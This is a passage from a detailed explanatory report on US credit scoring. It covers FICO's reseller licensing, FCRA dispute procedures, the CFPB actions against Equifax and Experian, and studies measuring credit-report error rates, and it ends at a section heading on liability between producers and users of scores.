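In October 2026 FICO kept the $10 price for lenders in its "Preferred Program" but had not announced its prices for direct licensing, according to *FICO holds pat on wholesale score pricing as credit overhaul accelerates* (Kingsley, 2026). By December FICO was denying that its pricing included a fee on closed loans. *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time* (Sexton, 2026) reports that a network of independent lenders had asked FICO to postpone the 2027 terms from 1 January until at least 1 April.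 In reply to complaints about cost, FICO said that resellers decide what lenders finally pay.

The change in who calculates the score could affect borrowers more than the price does. A software fault at one bureau usually affects only one of an applicant's three scores, but when a reseller calculates all three, a fault in its installation can affect them all. If it took 30 points off each score in the earlier example, the scores would be 660, 670 and 680. The middle score would fall below the cut-off, but the gaps between the three would not change, so the reseller's statistical check would not detect the fault. However, the fault would affect only that reseller's customers, whereas a fault at Equifax can reach lenders everywhere. As another check, a reseller could compare its FICO scores with VantageScores from the bureaus.

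Wells Fargo analyst Jason Haas said on a call with investors that lenders were concerned about liability for scores that resellers calculate. FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, called the concern "misplaced" because the resellers would use the same algorithm and technology as the bureaus, according to Deep Stock Research. This answers only part of the concern, because the same algorithm gives a wrong score if another company prepares the inputs badly. Equifax's 2022 error, for example, was in the code that prepared inputs for the model.

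According to Mortgage Professional's *CDIA warns FICO’s new pricing will raise costs for lenders and consumers*, the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, says the programme brings operational costs and risks for resellers and lenders. Its members have a reason to oppose the programme, since Citigroup analysts estimated it could reduce the bureaus' earnings by 10% to 15%. Still, the association is probably right about the risks, because resellers are taking on work that the bureaus used to do.

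It is unclear whether the Act requires a reseller in this new role to correct a score it miscalculates. A reseller that merely relayed a bureau's score could say that it did not cause a miscalculation. If its own installation miscalculates the score, the error results from its own act, and the 20-day deadline for correcting or deleting the item could apply. But the 2003 exemption from disputes about another company's scores, in section 1681g(f), covers any agency that distributes them unless it "develops or modifies" them. A reseller that runs FICO's software unchanged arguably does neither. The person could reply that this exemption limits only the duties in section 1681g(f), and that the reseller still has a separate duty to correct its own errors.

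The disclosure of a score's origin also becomes less reliable. Section 1681g(f) requires disclosing the name of whoever provided the score "or" the credit file, a wording that made no difference when a bureau provided both. With a licensed reseller, a notice naming only Experian could satisfy the section even though Experian did not calculate the score. Lenders may not notice the change either, because FICO tells them they don't need to do anything if their reseller takes part.

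If a reseller's fault harmed borrowers, they could sue it for failing to follow reasonable accuracy procedures, and Judge May's ruling in the Equifax case would help them argue that this duty covers miscalculated scores. But a much smaller company might be unable to afford a settlement like the $100 million one Equifax agreed to. The reseller might try to recover some of the money from FICO, depending on their contract, but resellers may have little power to negotiate its terms. Eric Ellman, president of the resellers' trade association, described its members as "price-takers, not price-makers" in National Mortgage Professional's *FICO’s Direct License Program Shakes Up Mortgage Credit Scoring*.

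## How a disputed item is investigated, corrected and kept corrected

A credit bureau receives disputes directly from the people in its files and from resellers, which forward disputes about errors they did not cause. The FCRA sets a deadline for almost every step that follows. This procedure matters because a bank that reports a false late payment in good faith usually has no duty to look for the mistake until somebody disputes it.

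### The steps and their deadlines

Suppose the mortgage applicant tells the bureau in writing that she paid her card bill on time, and encloses a bank statement showing the payment. Section 1681i sets out the bureau's duties, and section 1681s-2(b) sets out those of the bank that issued the card.

| Step | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the furnisher of the dispute | Bureau | 5 business days after receiving it |
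| Investigate and report the result | Furnisher | Before the bureau's own deadline to finish |
| Finish the reinvestigation and correct or delete the item if necessary | Bureau | 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more relevant information in the meantime |
| Send the person the result and a revised report | Bureau | 5 business days after finishing |
| Tell the person if a deleted item goes back into the file | Bureau | 5 business days after the reinsertion |
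| Notify earlier recipients of the report | Bureau, if the person asks | None stated |

The Act calls the bureau's inquiry a *reinvestigation*, even if nobody has investigated the item before. The bureau must carry it out free of charge, consider all the relevant information the person submits, and pass that information to the furnisher. It can refuse a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the letter contains too little information to investigate. If it refuses, it must tell the person why within five business days.

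The bank must review what the bureau sends. If it finds the item is wrong, it must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it reported the item, so a dispute at one bureau should lead to corrections at all three. If the applicant complains only to the bank, federal rules generally require the bank to investigate, but she can't sue if it doesn't.

The bureau must delete or modify any item it cannot verify, even if the item is true. This favours the person scored, since companies hold most of the records. It also gives people a reason to dispute accurate debts, in the hope that the lender replies late or has lost the paperwork.

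The Act does not specify how thoroughly a furnisher must investigate before it calls an item verified. In *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a woman who said she had only been an authorised user of her former husband's credit card and did not owe the debt. MBNA's staff had compared her dispute with the company's computer records but not looked for the original application. The court upheld a jury's verdict against MBNA and said a bank without the documents could at least have told the bureaus that it could not verify the debt conclusively.

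Regulators can also enforce furnishers' duties. In January 2025 American Honda Finance, which lends to car buyers, agreed to pay $10.3 million to customers and a $2.5 million penalty. The CFPB had found that the company reported inaccurate information over five years, corrected errors slowly and handled disputes unreasonably (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, 2026, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update*).

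### How Equifax handled 765,000 disputes a month

The CFPB's 2025 order against Equifax, which also covered the miscalculated credit scores, describes in unusual detail how the procedure worked in practice. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, which cover conduct going back to at least October 2017. According to the CFPB, the company handled about 765,000 disputes a month.

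For most disputes about a debt, Equifax used e-OSCAR, an electronic exchange that it owns with three other agencies. Equifax sent the furnisher a form with one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, sometimes a short text, and any supporting documents. People who filed online had to choose from prewritten descriptions that matched fewer than a quarter of Equifax's codes. For disputes by post or phone, Equifax's procedures encouraged staff to choose from a few common, generic codes.

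The furnisher answered with a two-digit code indicating that the item was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The furnisher could add corrected account data but could not explain what it had checked. Equifax accepted the answer without review in the vast majority of disputes, and the CFPB found that it did so even when the person's documents contradicted the furnisher.

This process can catch an error that arose between the bank and the bureau. It is much worse at catching an error in the bank's own ledger, like the one affecting the mortgage applicant. If the bank checks the disputed payment against that ledger, it will find the same false entry and report that the item is accurate.

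Her bank statement is independent evidence, but Equifax might well have ignored it. The company's policy generally required documents to show the person's name, address and full account number, and it rejected otherwise reliable documents that showed only part of the number. It did not publish these criteria or tell people when or why a document had failed to meet them. Its staff did not review most of the documents people submitted online, which broke the company's own policy.

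The number of disputes explains some of the automation. If an employee spent ten minutes on each one, Equifax would need about 800 people working full time. But it could have reserved human review for cases in which the documents contradicted the furnisher's answer. It could also have had staff check disputed bankruptcy records in PACER, the federal courts' low-cost online records system, but its policies did not provide for this, even when the person had sent evidence against its data vendor's answer.

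The results could also be hard to understand. Some letters said both that Equifax had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still in progress when it had finished.

Equifax presumed a dispute was frivolous if the person had already sent two about the same item within 90 days, unless the new one contained new information. It had no adequate way to tell whether the person was repeating a baseless claim or the earlier investigations had been poor, partly because it kept records of past disputes in several systems.

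### Deleted debts that return

After a bureau deletes a disputed item as inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, it may put the item back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must then notify the person, name the furnisher, and explain that the person can add a statement to the file. It must also have reasonable procedures to prevent deleted items from reappearing.

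Equifax usually hid deleted items instead of erasing them, so that its software could recognise them if a furnisher sent them again. In some cases it erased them and had nothing to compare new entries with. Where a hidden record existed, the software generally blocked a new entry only if certain fields matched exactly or almost exactly.

Suppose a bureau deletes a $900 debt after a dispute, and the lender later sells the debt to a collection company. The collector reports it under its own name and account number. The software treats it as a new debt, so the collector does not have to certify anything and the person receives no notice. According to the CFPB, any new furnisher could get past Equifax's check this way. Equifax also treated complaints about reappearing debts as ordinary new disputes because it had no code for reinsertions.

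Looser matching could lead a bureau to mistake a genuine second debt for the deleted one. But some details, such as the original creditor and the date of the first missed payment, should stay the same when a debt changes hands. A bureau could compare those details and, if they matched, ask the new furnisher to certify the item.

### The CFPB's case against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, making many of the same accusations as in its order against Equifax ten days later. Judge Michelle Williams Court summarised them in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Experian denies wrongdoing.

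The CFPB alleges that Experian failed to forward more than two million disputes to furnishers on time between January 2018 and October 2021. When people gave specific reasons for a dispute, Experian allegedly sent the furnisher a code meaning they had not given any. It also allegedly accepted impossible answers, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a first missed payment a month after the borrower had paid off the loan.

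The complaint also alleges the opposite error, that Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts between February 2019 and February 2020 instead of investigating them within 30 days. Deletion helps people whose debts are false, but it also removes true information that lenders rely on. It can also hurt someone who only wanted to correct one payment on an account otherwise in good standing.

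Experian argued that courts had approved its reliance on e-OSCAR and that the CFPB had praised its automated procedures. The judge answered that, under settled law, relying solely on e-OSCAR is not enough to show a reasonable investigation. She distinguished earlier cases that bureaus had won because they had no reason to doubt the furnisher. On this view, a bureau can often accept a furnisher's answer, but it needs to notice evidence that the answer is wrong.

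She also held that the CFPB, unlike private plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit under *Shaw*, does not have to show that any particular report was inaccurate. A regulator can therefore challenge a bad procedure before anyone has proved that it left an error in a report. She added that the Act's rule on reinsertion is not limited to cases in which the original furnisher reports the item again.

In the same May 2025 ruling, however, the judge dismissed two CFPB claims of unfair practices because the complaint had not shown that Experian's codes, or its deference to furnishers, had led to inaccurate reports. She also dismissed claims about older conduct because they were filed too late, but allowed the CFPB to amend them.

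The case has continued under the new administration. In March 2025 the judge refused to pause it for a review by the CFPB's new acting director, according to Law360. The CFPB then filed two amended complaints, and in the second it again accuses Experian of relying too heavily on furnishers. The older claims survived another challenge in October, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025). In January 2026 the court struck out one of Experian's defences, that the CFPB had waited too long to sue, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026). The case was then in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, according to the CFPB's page on the lawsuit, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

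### Disputes about what the law says

A person may agree with a bureau about what happened but disagree about whether those events created a debt. Courts differ on whether the bureau must investigate this kind of dispute.

In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), borrowers claimed that their payday loans were void under state law. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the credit bureau did not have to decide whether the loans were void. A bureau is neither a court nor a party to the loan, so it is poorly placed to choose between two readings of a statute.

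*Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023) concerned a final payment that a woman said her car lease did not require. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, declined to draw a line between facts and law. Its test is whether the information is objectively and readily verifiable. Under that test, a credit bureau may have to read a lease that has a plain answer, but it does not have to resolve an unsettled legal question.

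These approaches may differ less in practice than they seem to, because people can describe the same error as either legal or factual. In a case from Illinois, where *Denan* applies, a woman's report showed a growing debt although her card issuer had credited the fees and interest back to her. The three bureaus called this a legal disagreement about the card contract. She replied that they could have found the error with her billing statements and "simple arithmetic". The court let her case continue because she alleged facts that could be checked objectively, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

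Furnishers have less excuse than bureaus for avoiding legal questions, since they know their own contracts and are trying to collect the money. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a furnisher's investigation may have to cover such questions. The question in that case was whether Arizona law had cancelled a debt after a foreclosure. In 2010, the same court had excused bureaus from judging whether debts are valid. This division seems sensible as long as the bureau accurately tells the furnisher what the legal objection is, which a numeric code is unlikely to do.

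### Whether a person can dispute the score

A person can dispute any "item of information" in their file, which the Act defines as all the information about them "recorded and retained" by the agency. A bureau that calculates a credit score for each request without keeping it can argue that the score was never in the file. The applicant would then have to dispute the late payment and rely on the next calculation to produce a better score.

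That works for errors in the data, but not for a miscalculation like Equifax's in 2022, which left the files correct.

An AI hiring vendor that stores its match scores would find this argument harder to make. It also could not easily use the 2003 exemption for agencies that distribute other companies' credit scores, because it develops its own. The exemption may imply that an agency that develops its own scores must process disputes about them. But Congress also left scores out of the file disclosure, which suggests that it did not expect people to correct them through the ordinary procedure.

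Even if the right applied, a vendor reinvestigating a match score could establish only whether it had scored the right person, used the right CV and run the software correctly, not whether the applicant deserved a 4 instead of a 2.

### More complaints, and who writes them

Complaints about credit reporting have grown sharply. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints about all financial products in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 and about 352,000 in 2019. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or other consumer reports. These figures count complaints to the regulator, not disputes with bureaus, and one person can complain about several companies at once. Federal consumer protection lawsuits also reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting, according to a report by the legal analytics company Lex Machina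 described in Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Lex Machina expects AI tools to prompt more lawsuits.

The CFPB now attributes much of the growth to abuse, and blames credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative items, and social media influencers who recommend mass complaints. It also says that language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious submissions. The credit industry has raised a similar concern. According to Kuehn and colleagues, it opposed a 2024 proposal to let victims of coerced debt use the remedies for identity theft, partly because it thought credit-repair firms would exploit those remedies.

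The deletion rule gives such firms a plausible business. A company must respond to each dispute within a fixed time, and if it can't, the item comes out of the file whether or not it was true. If Experian deleted 100,000 accounts without investigating them, as alleged, sending many disputes can work. A language model makes each letter almost free to write but doesn't reduce the furnisher's cost of finding an old contract.

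The numbers only partly support this explanation. Companies returned about 470,000 of the 2025 complaints because they suspected fraud, and another 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these were about 9% of the 5.98 million complaints the CFPB sent them. One bureau made more than 90% of the fraud reports. The CFPB's form lets people send one complaint to several bureaus, so it seems more likely that this bureau applied a different standard than that it attracted nearly all the fraud.

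The CFPB does not report how many complaints AI wrote. The total number of complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started the rise, though it may have accelerated it.

Companies also reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit report, in 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints they received in 2025, or about two million complaints. In some of these cases, companies may have deleted accurate debts because they were not worth defending. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many complaints were justified, but it makes it hard to dismiss most of them as baseless.

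The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) says that about 90% of people complaining about each bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. Experian's records confirmed this in at least about 90% of cases in nearly every month after early 2024, while Equifax confirmed it in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. People are unlikely to be so much more truthful about Experian, so the bureaus probably search their records differently or count different things as a dispute. The scattered records that the CFPB described at Equifax may partly explain its lower figure.

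The CFPB has changed its complaint process in response, as Berry (2026) describes in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. It now directs people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency, and it plans stronger identity checks. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that the new process also includes a standard way for credit bureaus to handle complaints. The agency has also said it will stop publishing people's descriptions of their complaints, which consumer advocates warn will make patterns of misconduct harder to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

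Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center called the dispute-first requirement "an effort to stifle complaints" in a statement published by Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of advocacy groups. She said that the law creating the CFPB does not require people to contact a bureau first. The CFPB can cite an FCRA provision that requires it to forward complaints from people who appear to have already disputed an item, but that provision does not forbid it from accepting complaints from others.

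The National Consumer Law Center's *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit* quotes Wu's broader criticism that bureaus have carried out "terrible and perfunctory" investigations for decades. If she is right, some of the extra volume comes from people who have to dispute the same error several times. Sending them back to the bureau first would reduce complaints to the regulator without reducing errors.

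Genuine disputes will probably become harder to tell from spurious ones by their wording. Two people with real errors may ask the same chatbot for help and send almost identical letters, and a firm disputing accurately reported debts can have a model write every letter differently. Evidence is a better test, but a bureau has to read it. A bank statement that contradicts the report deserves attention whoever wrote the letter.

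### What a correction does not reach

Suppose the bureau reads the applicant's statement and removes the late payment. Her file is correct, but the lender that refused her still has the old report. Under section 1681i(d), she can ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the item within the past six months, or two years if the report was for employment, but she has to name each recipient.

The list of recipients that the bureau must give the consumer can help, but it covers a longer period than the right to a notice. If she discovers the error nine months after a refusal, she can see that lender's name but can no longer require the bureau to notify it. The section also covers deleted and disputed items, not modified ones, so a bureau that changed "late" to "paid on time" might argue that it owed no notice, although she could reply that it had deleted the false entry.

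The Act does not require a lender that receives the notice to do anything. The lender need not rerun the underwriting software, reconsider the refusal or lower the interest rate on a loan it has already made. The applicant can apply again, but by then someone else may have bought the house. The period is longer for job applicants, at two years, but the employer will probably have filled the position.

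The procedure also doesn't cover models trained on incorrect data. A lender may have copied the late payment into the records it uses to train its own model to predict defaults. One false entry among millions has almost no effect on the model, but a systematic error can change its predictions. When Great Lakes misreported the suspended loans of up to five million student borrowers in 2020, it labelled many people who were in no particular difficulty as having deferred their payments. A model trained on those uncorrected records could have learned to treat a deferment as a weaker sign of risk than it normally is. Correcting the borrowers' files would not change that model, and the people it later misjudged might have no errors in their own files to dispute.

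## What studies of credit-report errors measured

A false late payment on a credit report looks the same as a true one, so researchers can't count errors by reading the reports alone. They have to ask the people scored, who may be mistaken, or the companies that supplied the data, whose own records may contain the same mistake. The most thorough American study, which the FTC finished in 2012, used the dispute procedure to ask both. Participants checked their reports and disputed apparent errors, and the FTC counted the changes the credit bureaus made.

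### How the FTC study worked

The three bureaus supplied a random sample of people with credit files, and the FTC wrote to about 28,500 of them. Only 3.9% of those who received a letter took part. In two pilot studies, people with low scores had been less likely to answer, so this time the FTC sent them more invitations and offered $75 instead of $25. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), the scores of the final 1,001 participants closely matched the national distribution.

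Each participant reviewed their credit reports by phone with a trained associate. There were usually three reports per participant, one from each bureau, and 2,968 in all. They looked for *potentially material* errors, which are errors in the kinds of information that affect a credit score, such as late payments, balances and debts in collection. A misspelled name or an old address did not count. When a participant found an error, the associate wrote a dispute letter and sent it to the participant with postage paid. The participant only had to sign it, add some identifying details and mail it.

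At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained the reports again to see what the bureaus had changed. Credit reports also change for reasons unrelated to disputes, as balances move and old entries drop off. To isolate the effect of the corrections, FICO analysts applied only the bureau's dispute-related changes to the original report and recalculated the score.

Because so few people accepted the invitation, the participants may not have been representative. Those who already suspected an error had more reason to join, which would inflate the results. But the participants were younger and much better educated than the population, and in this study the youngest and best-educated people tended to have fewer errors. The FTC expected the overall bias to be modest.

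### From 26% to 5%

| Stage | People (of 1,001) | Reports (of 2,968) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant disputed a potentially material error | 262 (26.2%) | 572 (19.3%) |
| Bureau changed something in response | 206 (20.6%) | 399 (13.4%) |
| Credit score changed | 129 (12.9%) | 211 (7.1%) |
| Score moved into a better risk tier | 52 (5.2%) | 65 (2.2%) |

The FTC's widely quoted figure of one person in five comes from the second row, which counts any change a bureau made after a dispute as a confirmed error. This can overcount errors, since bureaus must also delete true items that they cannot verify. It can also undercount them, since a furnisher may confirm its own mistake.

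Counting only people who had every disputed item changed halves the figure, to 97 people, or 9.7%. Another 109 got some changes but still had at least one item they considered wrong, and 56 got no changes. FICO also calculated that if the participants had been right about everything, 11.6% of reports would have gained points, compared with the 6.6% that did.

Of the 206 people whose reports were corrected, 77 saw no change in any score, since a score depends on the whole file and correcting one balance may not affect it. Scores rose on 195 reports. Half of those increases were less than 15 points, but 27 people gained more than 50 points on at least one report.

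The last row of the table is the study's closest measure of harm. The FTC used FICO's published car-loan thresholds of 590, 620, 660, 690 and 720. In May 2012 the interest rate on a five-year car loan could be as low as 3.7% for borrowers in the top tier and as high as 17.3% for those with scores from 500 to 589.

The 5% figure depends on where the thresholds are. With four bands that the CFPB had used, the share of people who moved up fell to 3.7%, because there were fewer thresholds to cross.

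The FTC's Maneesha Mithal told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that one participant in 20 had an error that likely made credit more expensive. This may overstate the effect on mortgages, because the FTC counted a person if any one of the three scores moved into a better tier, and a mortgage lender that uses the middle score might not have seen a difference. Turner, Varghese and colleagues point out in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (2013) that 4.1% of people in the FTC's data had at least one score that changed by 30 points or more, but the average of the three scores changed that much for only 1.6%.

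### Why the same data give 5% and 2.2%

The 65 reports that moved into a better tier belonged to 52 people. These were 2.2% of the 2,968 reports and 5.2% of the 1,001 people. The share of people is higher because most people have three reports, and one affected report is enough to count a person as affected.

How much higher it is depends on whether the errors fall on the same people. Suppose each report had a 2.2% chance of such an error, regardless of what was in the person's other two reports. The chance that at least one of the three had an error would then be

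1 − (1 − 0.022)³ ≈ 6.5%,

or about 65 people. The FTC found 52, so the errors were somewhat clustered. The clustering is easier to see in the number of people with more than one affected report. If the errors were independent, there would be one or two such people. Since 52 people had 65 affected reports between them, there were at least seven.

The gap is much wider in the first row of the table. Disputed errors appeared in 19.3% of reports. If they had occurred independently across reports, about 47% of people would have had at least one report with a disputed error, but only 26% did.

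Some of this clustering arises because certain people have more errors of every kind, and some because one furnisher sends the same mistake to all three bureaus. The FTC's count of individual items shows that the second cause is substantial. Of 934 distinct items with known outcomes, participants disputed 376 (40%) at two or three bureaus, including 177 at all three. A lender or reseller that looks for disagreements between the three files could not detect an error that appears in all of them, because the files agree.

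The clustering is weaker for tier changes, probably because a person's three scores usually differ, so the same correction may move one score across a threshold but not the others. When a person disputed the same item at two bureaus, the bureaus took different actions 23% of the time, and with three bureaus the figure was 31%. In these cases, at least one bureau probably kept a false entry or removed a true one.

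### Whose reports had errors

Errors were more common among people with low scores, partly because incorrect negative entries lower scores. Of the 133 Black participants, 29 (22%) had an error whose correction changed a score, compared with 86 of the 775 white participants (11%). After the FTC adjusted for credit score, age, sex, education and income, white participants' odds of having such an error were still about 40% lower than those of other participants.

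The FTC suggests this is because some files have more opportunities for mistakes. Non-white participants averaged 2.57 debts in collection on their reports, compared with 0.72 for white participants. Collection debts often change hands, and participants frequently said the ones on their reports belonged to somebody else. They disputed 413 collection entries for this reason, and the bureaus changed about half.

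The FTC did not design the study to compare groups and warned that the sample was small for this purpose. But if its explanation is right, a score can be less reliable for one group even when the bureau handles every entry with equal care.

### People whose disputes failed

In 2015 the FTC reported on a follow-up survey of 121 participants who had been left with at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, and 84 still believed that some of it was wrong. The 11.6% figure assumes that participants were right about everything. Nearly a third of this group changed their minds, so the figure is probably too high.

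The other 84 could still have been mistaken, because nobody checked their claims independently. According to the FTC, 42 of them planned to give up their disputes and only 38 intended to continue. A bureau that judged its accuracy by the number of people still complaining would count the 42 as satisfied once they gave up.

The FTC also looked for negative information that disappeared after a dispute and later reappeared. It found two cases, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed. That is much rarer than the CFPB's later account of Equifax's weak checks might suggest, though two cases are too few to give a precise rate. Even 1% would be a large number of people at a company that handles hundreds of thousands of disputes a month.

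### A study that the industry paid for

The Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a think tank, published a much lower estimate a year before the FTC finished. In *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports*, Turner, Walker and Varghese also asked people to check their reports and dispute the errors, and measured the effect on scores. Only 0.5% of the reports moved into a better tier. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the bureaus, paid for the study but describes it as "independent".

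PERC's 0.5% is a share of credit reports, while the FTC's 5% is a share of people, so the tenfold gap between them overstates how much the studies disagree. The comparable FTC figure is 2.2% of reports, about four times PERC's. Turner and colleagues warn against confusing the two measures in their 2013 comparison of the studies, but the paper's abstract describes the FTC's 2.2% as a share of participants. PERC could not easily have produced a figure for people, because 62% of its participants looked at only one report.

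PERC's study was larger, with 2,338 people and 3,876 reports. A market research firm recruited the participants from its panel to match the census on age, income, race and other characteristics, but not on credit scores, which the firm did not have. People with high scores were overrepresented. On the VantageScore scale used at the time, which ran up to 990, 53% of participants scored above 800, compared with 42% of people with credit files.

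The other main difference was how much help participants received. PERC gave its participants a guidebook, and they checked their reports and filed disputes on their own. They noticed possible errors of some kind in 19% of reports, not far below the 24% in the FTC study. But they disputed score-related information on only 5.4% of reports, compared with 19.3% in the FTC study, where an associate wrote the dispute letters.

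In a reply to its critics, PERC defended its decision not to use coaches. It argued that having to discuss a credit report with a stranger could put off people who were short of time or valued their privacy, and that some people might tell a coach that an embarrassing debt was false. The first worry has little support, since PERC's response rate of 4.1% was almost the same as the FTC's. The second is more plausible, because the bureaus changed 86% of the reports that PERC's participants disputed but only 70% of those in the FTC study, so the FTC's coached participants may have made more weak claims. Another possible explanation is that people without coaches pursued only the most obvious errors.

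Turner and colleagues later estimated what PERC would have found if the participants who noticed errors but did not dispute them had got the same results as those who disputed them. The share of reports with a higher score rose from 3.1% to 6.4%, close to the FTC's 6.6%. On one of PERC's sets of tiers, the share with a better tier rose from about 0.6% to 1.2%, still below the FTC's 2.2%.

This adjustment is probably too large. When PERC's recruiter asked people why they did not plan to dispute, 61% said the error was too minor or they weren't sure it was one. The two studies also used different scoring models and different tiers, which makes the remaining gap hard to interpret. PERC's funding is a reason to examine its choices closely, but the sample and the lack of help can explain much of its lower result.

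Turner and colleagues also point out that the share of people or files with errors can grow because files have become longer, even if no one has become more careless. Suppose a file combines data from ten companies, each of which has an error in 1% of its records. Close to 10% of files would then contain an error. Adding an eleventh company would raise the rate again, even if its data were as good as the others'. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system that combines ten vendors' scores.

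### Surveys of people who checked their own reports

Consumer Reports, a non-profit best known for testing products, has several times asked volunteers to check their credit reports for errors. Its surveys are more recent than the FTC's study, but it doesn't verify the errors that volunteers report. Nearly 6,000 people took part between February and April 2021, according to Consumer Reports (2021). Ejaz (2021), a policy analyst at the organisation, told Congress that 34% had found at least one error. Volunteers reported errors in personal details, such as names and addresses, more often (29%) than mistakes about an account (11%).

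In *Consumer Reports story includes false misleading information on credit report errors* (2021), the CDIA objected that the invitation used to recruit volunteers urged people to "hold credit bureaus accountable". This is a reasonable objection to treating 34% as a national estimate, because such an appeal attracts people who already have a grievance.

In February 2024 Consumer Reports repeated the exercise with the non-profit WorkMoney. Of 4,308 respondents, about a quarter could not get their credit report. Among the rest, 44% found an error, including 34% who found one in their personal information and 27% who found one in information about a debt.

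The jump from 11% to 27% for account and debt errors may reflect differences between the two groups of volunteers rather than a sharp decline in accuracy. WorkMoney invited its members by text message, and Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) acknowledges that the respondents were poorer than the country as a whole. About a third had household incomes below $20,000. If people with low incomes have more debts in collection, they also have more entries that could be wrong.

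Consumer Reports has also surveyed nationally representative samples of just over 2,000 adults, with much lower results. In January 2021, 12% of people who had ever checked a credit report said they had found an error, and 57% of them got it corrected after a dispute. The share reporting an error was 14% in January 2022 and 11% in October 2023. These surveys show no sign of a rapid decline in accuracy, but they may understate the number of errors because someone who glanced at a report years ago may have missed a mistake or forgotten it.

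The British figures are higher. In *Credit reports mistakes widespread*, the consumer group Which? reports that 32% of people who had checked their credit report in the past five years had found a mistake. The figure comes from an online survey of 4,193 adults that Which? commissioned in July 2024. Only 25% of the public had checked in that period, so about 8% of British adults knew of a mistake.

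None of these surveys covers the background checks that employers buy, which can do at least as much damage. The FTC's enforcement cases show what can go wrong but not how often. In 2012 the FTC accused HireRight Solutions, a large background-screening company, of reporting criminal records that courts had expunged, listing the same offence several times and including other people's records. HireRight paid a $2.6 million penalty. According to Mithal, the FTC alleged that people had lost jobs because of these failures. An applicant might notice somebody else's conviction more readily than a wrong credit card balance, but only if the employer or the screening company shows them the report.

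### Errors that the studies could not count

People who check their credit reports mostly look for entries that hurt their scores. In the FTC study, corrections lowered the score on only 16 reports, or 0.5% of all reports and 2.8% of disputed ones. The study's associates had warned participants that some disputes could reduce their scores. If a participant's only complaint was likely to do so, the associates referred that person to FICO's help desk. PERC's participants had no such adviser, and their scores fell on 17% of disputed reports.

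Some of those falls may have come from removing old accounts, which shortens a credit history, rather than from correcting errors in the person's favour. Still, the FTC said its figure almost certainly underestimated favourable errors. If errors raise scores as often as they lower them, the study missed nearly half of the errors, including most of those that cost lenders money.

The count also omits errors that nobody notices. In 1992, for example, the bureaus' trade association commissioned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to study people who had been refused credit. Of these people, 8% asked for their report, and 3% of those who received it had the refusal reversed. Multiplying the two figures implies that errors caused 0.24% of refusals, but this assumes that the 92% who never asked for their reports had no errors in them.

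Turner and colleagues suggest directly testing how many errors people miss by putting false entries into copies of their credit reports and counting how many they find. Software companies sometimes test their reviewers the same way. If people found half of the planted errors, researchers could roughly double their estimate of the real errors, provided the planted ones were about as easy to spot as the real ones.

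Researchers can find some errors without asking the people scored. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined 248,000 anonymous credit files from June 1999 and found that about a third of open revolving accounts, such as credit cards, lacked a credit limit. By June 2003 the share had fallen to 14%. When the limit was missing, scoring models reportedly often used the highest past balance instead, which could make a borrower seem closer to the limit and lower the score. A computer can count all the missing limits, even though few people would dispute them. This method cannot show whether a recorded late payment is true, so it can only complement the participants' checks.

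The rescoring could not reveal a fault in the scoring model either. FICO used the same kind of model before and after each correction, so if the model treated some borrowers unfairly, both scores would have had that flaw. Participants could also have missed an error like Equifax's in 2022, because they had no independent calculation to compare with their scores. The FTC added that its design could not detect a bureau sending a lender the wrong person's file, since participants saw their own reports and not the ones lenders received.

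The FTC's figures are also based on credit files from around 2011. Debts in collection made up about a third of the items that participants disputed, and the three bureaus have since stopped reporting many medical debts, including paid debts and those under $500. Error rates could be lower today for that reason, or higher because of newer kinds of data.

A snapshot is also a poor measure of how many people suffer an error over time. If 5.2% of people had an error serious enough to change their risk tier at any moment, and such errors lasted two years on average, about 2.6% of people would acquire a new one each year. If the errors lasted six months, about 10% would. FICO's recalculated scores could show which tier a participant should have been in, but not how many loans the participant had already taken out at a higher rate because of the error.

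## How law divides responsibility between the producer of a score and its user

If a wrong credit score stops someone from buying a house and somebody else buys it, correcting the credit file doesn't undo the loss. The person needs to know whether to claim against the lender that relied on the score, the company that produced it, or both. US law requires the lender to explain its decision but often makes nobody liable for an honest mistake. EU law has begun to place duties on the producer as well.

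### Who should bear the cost

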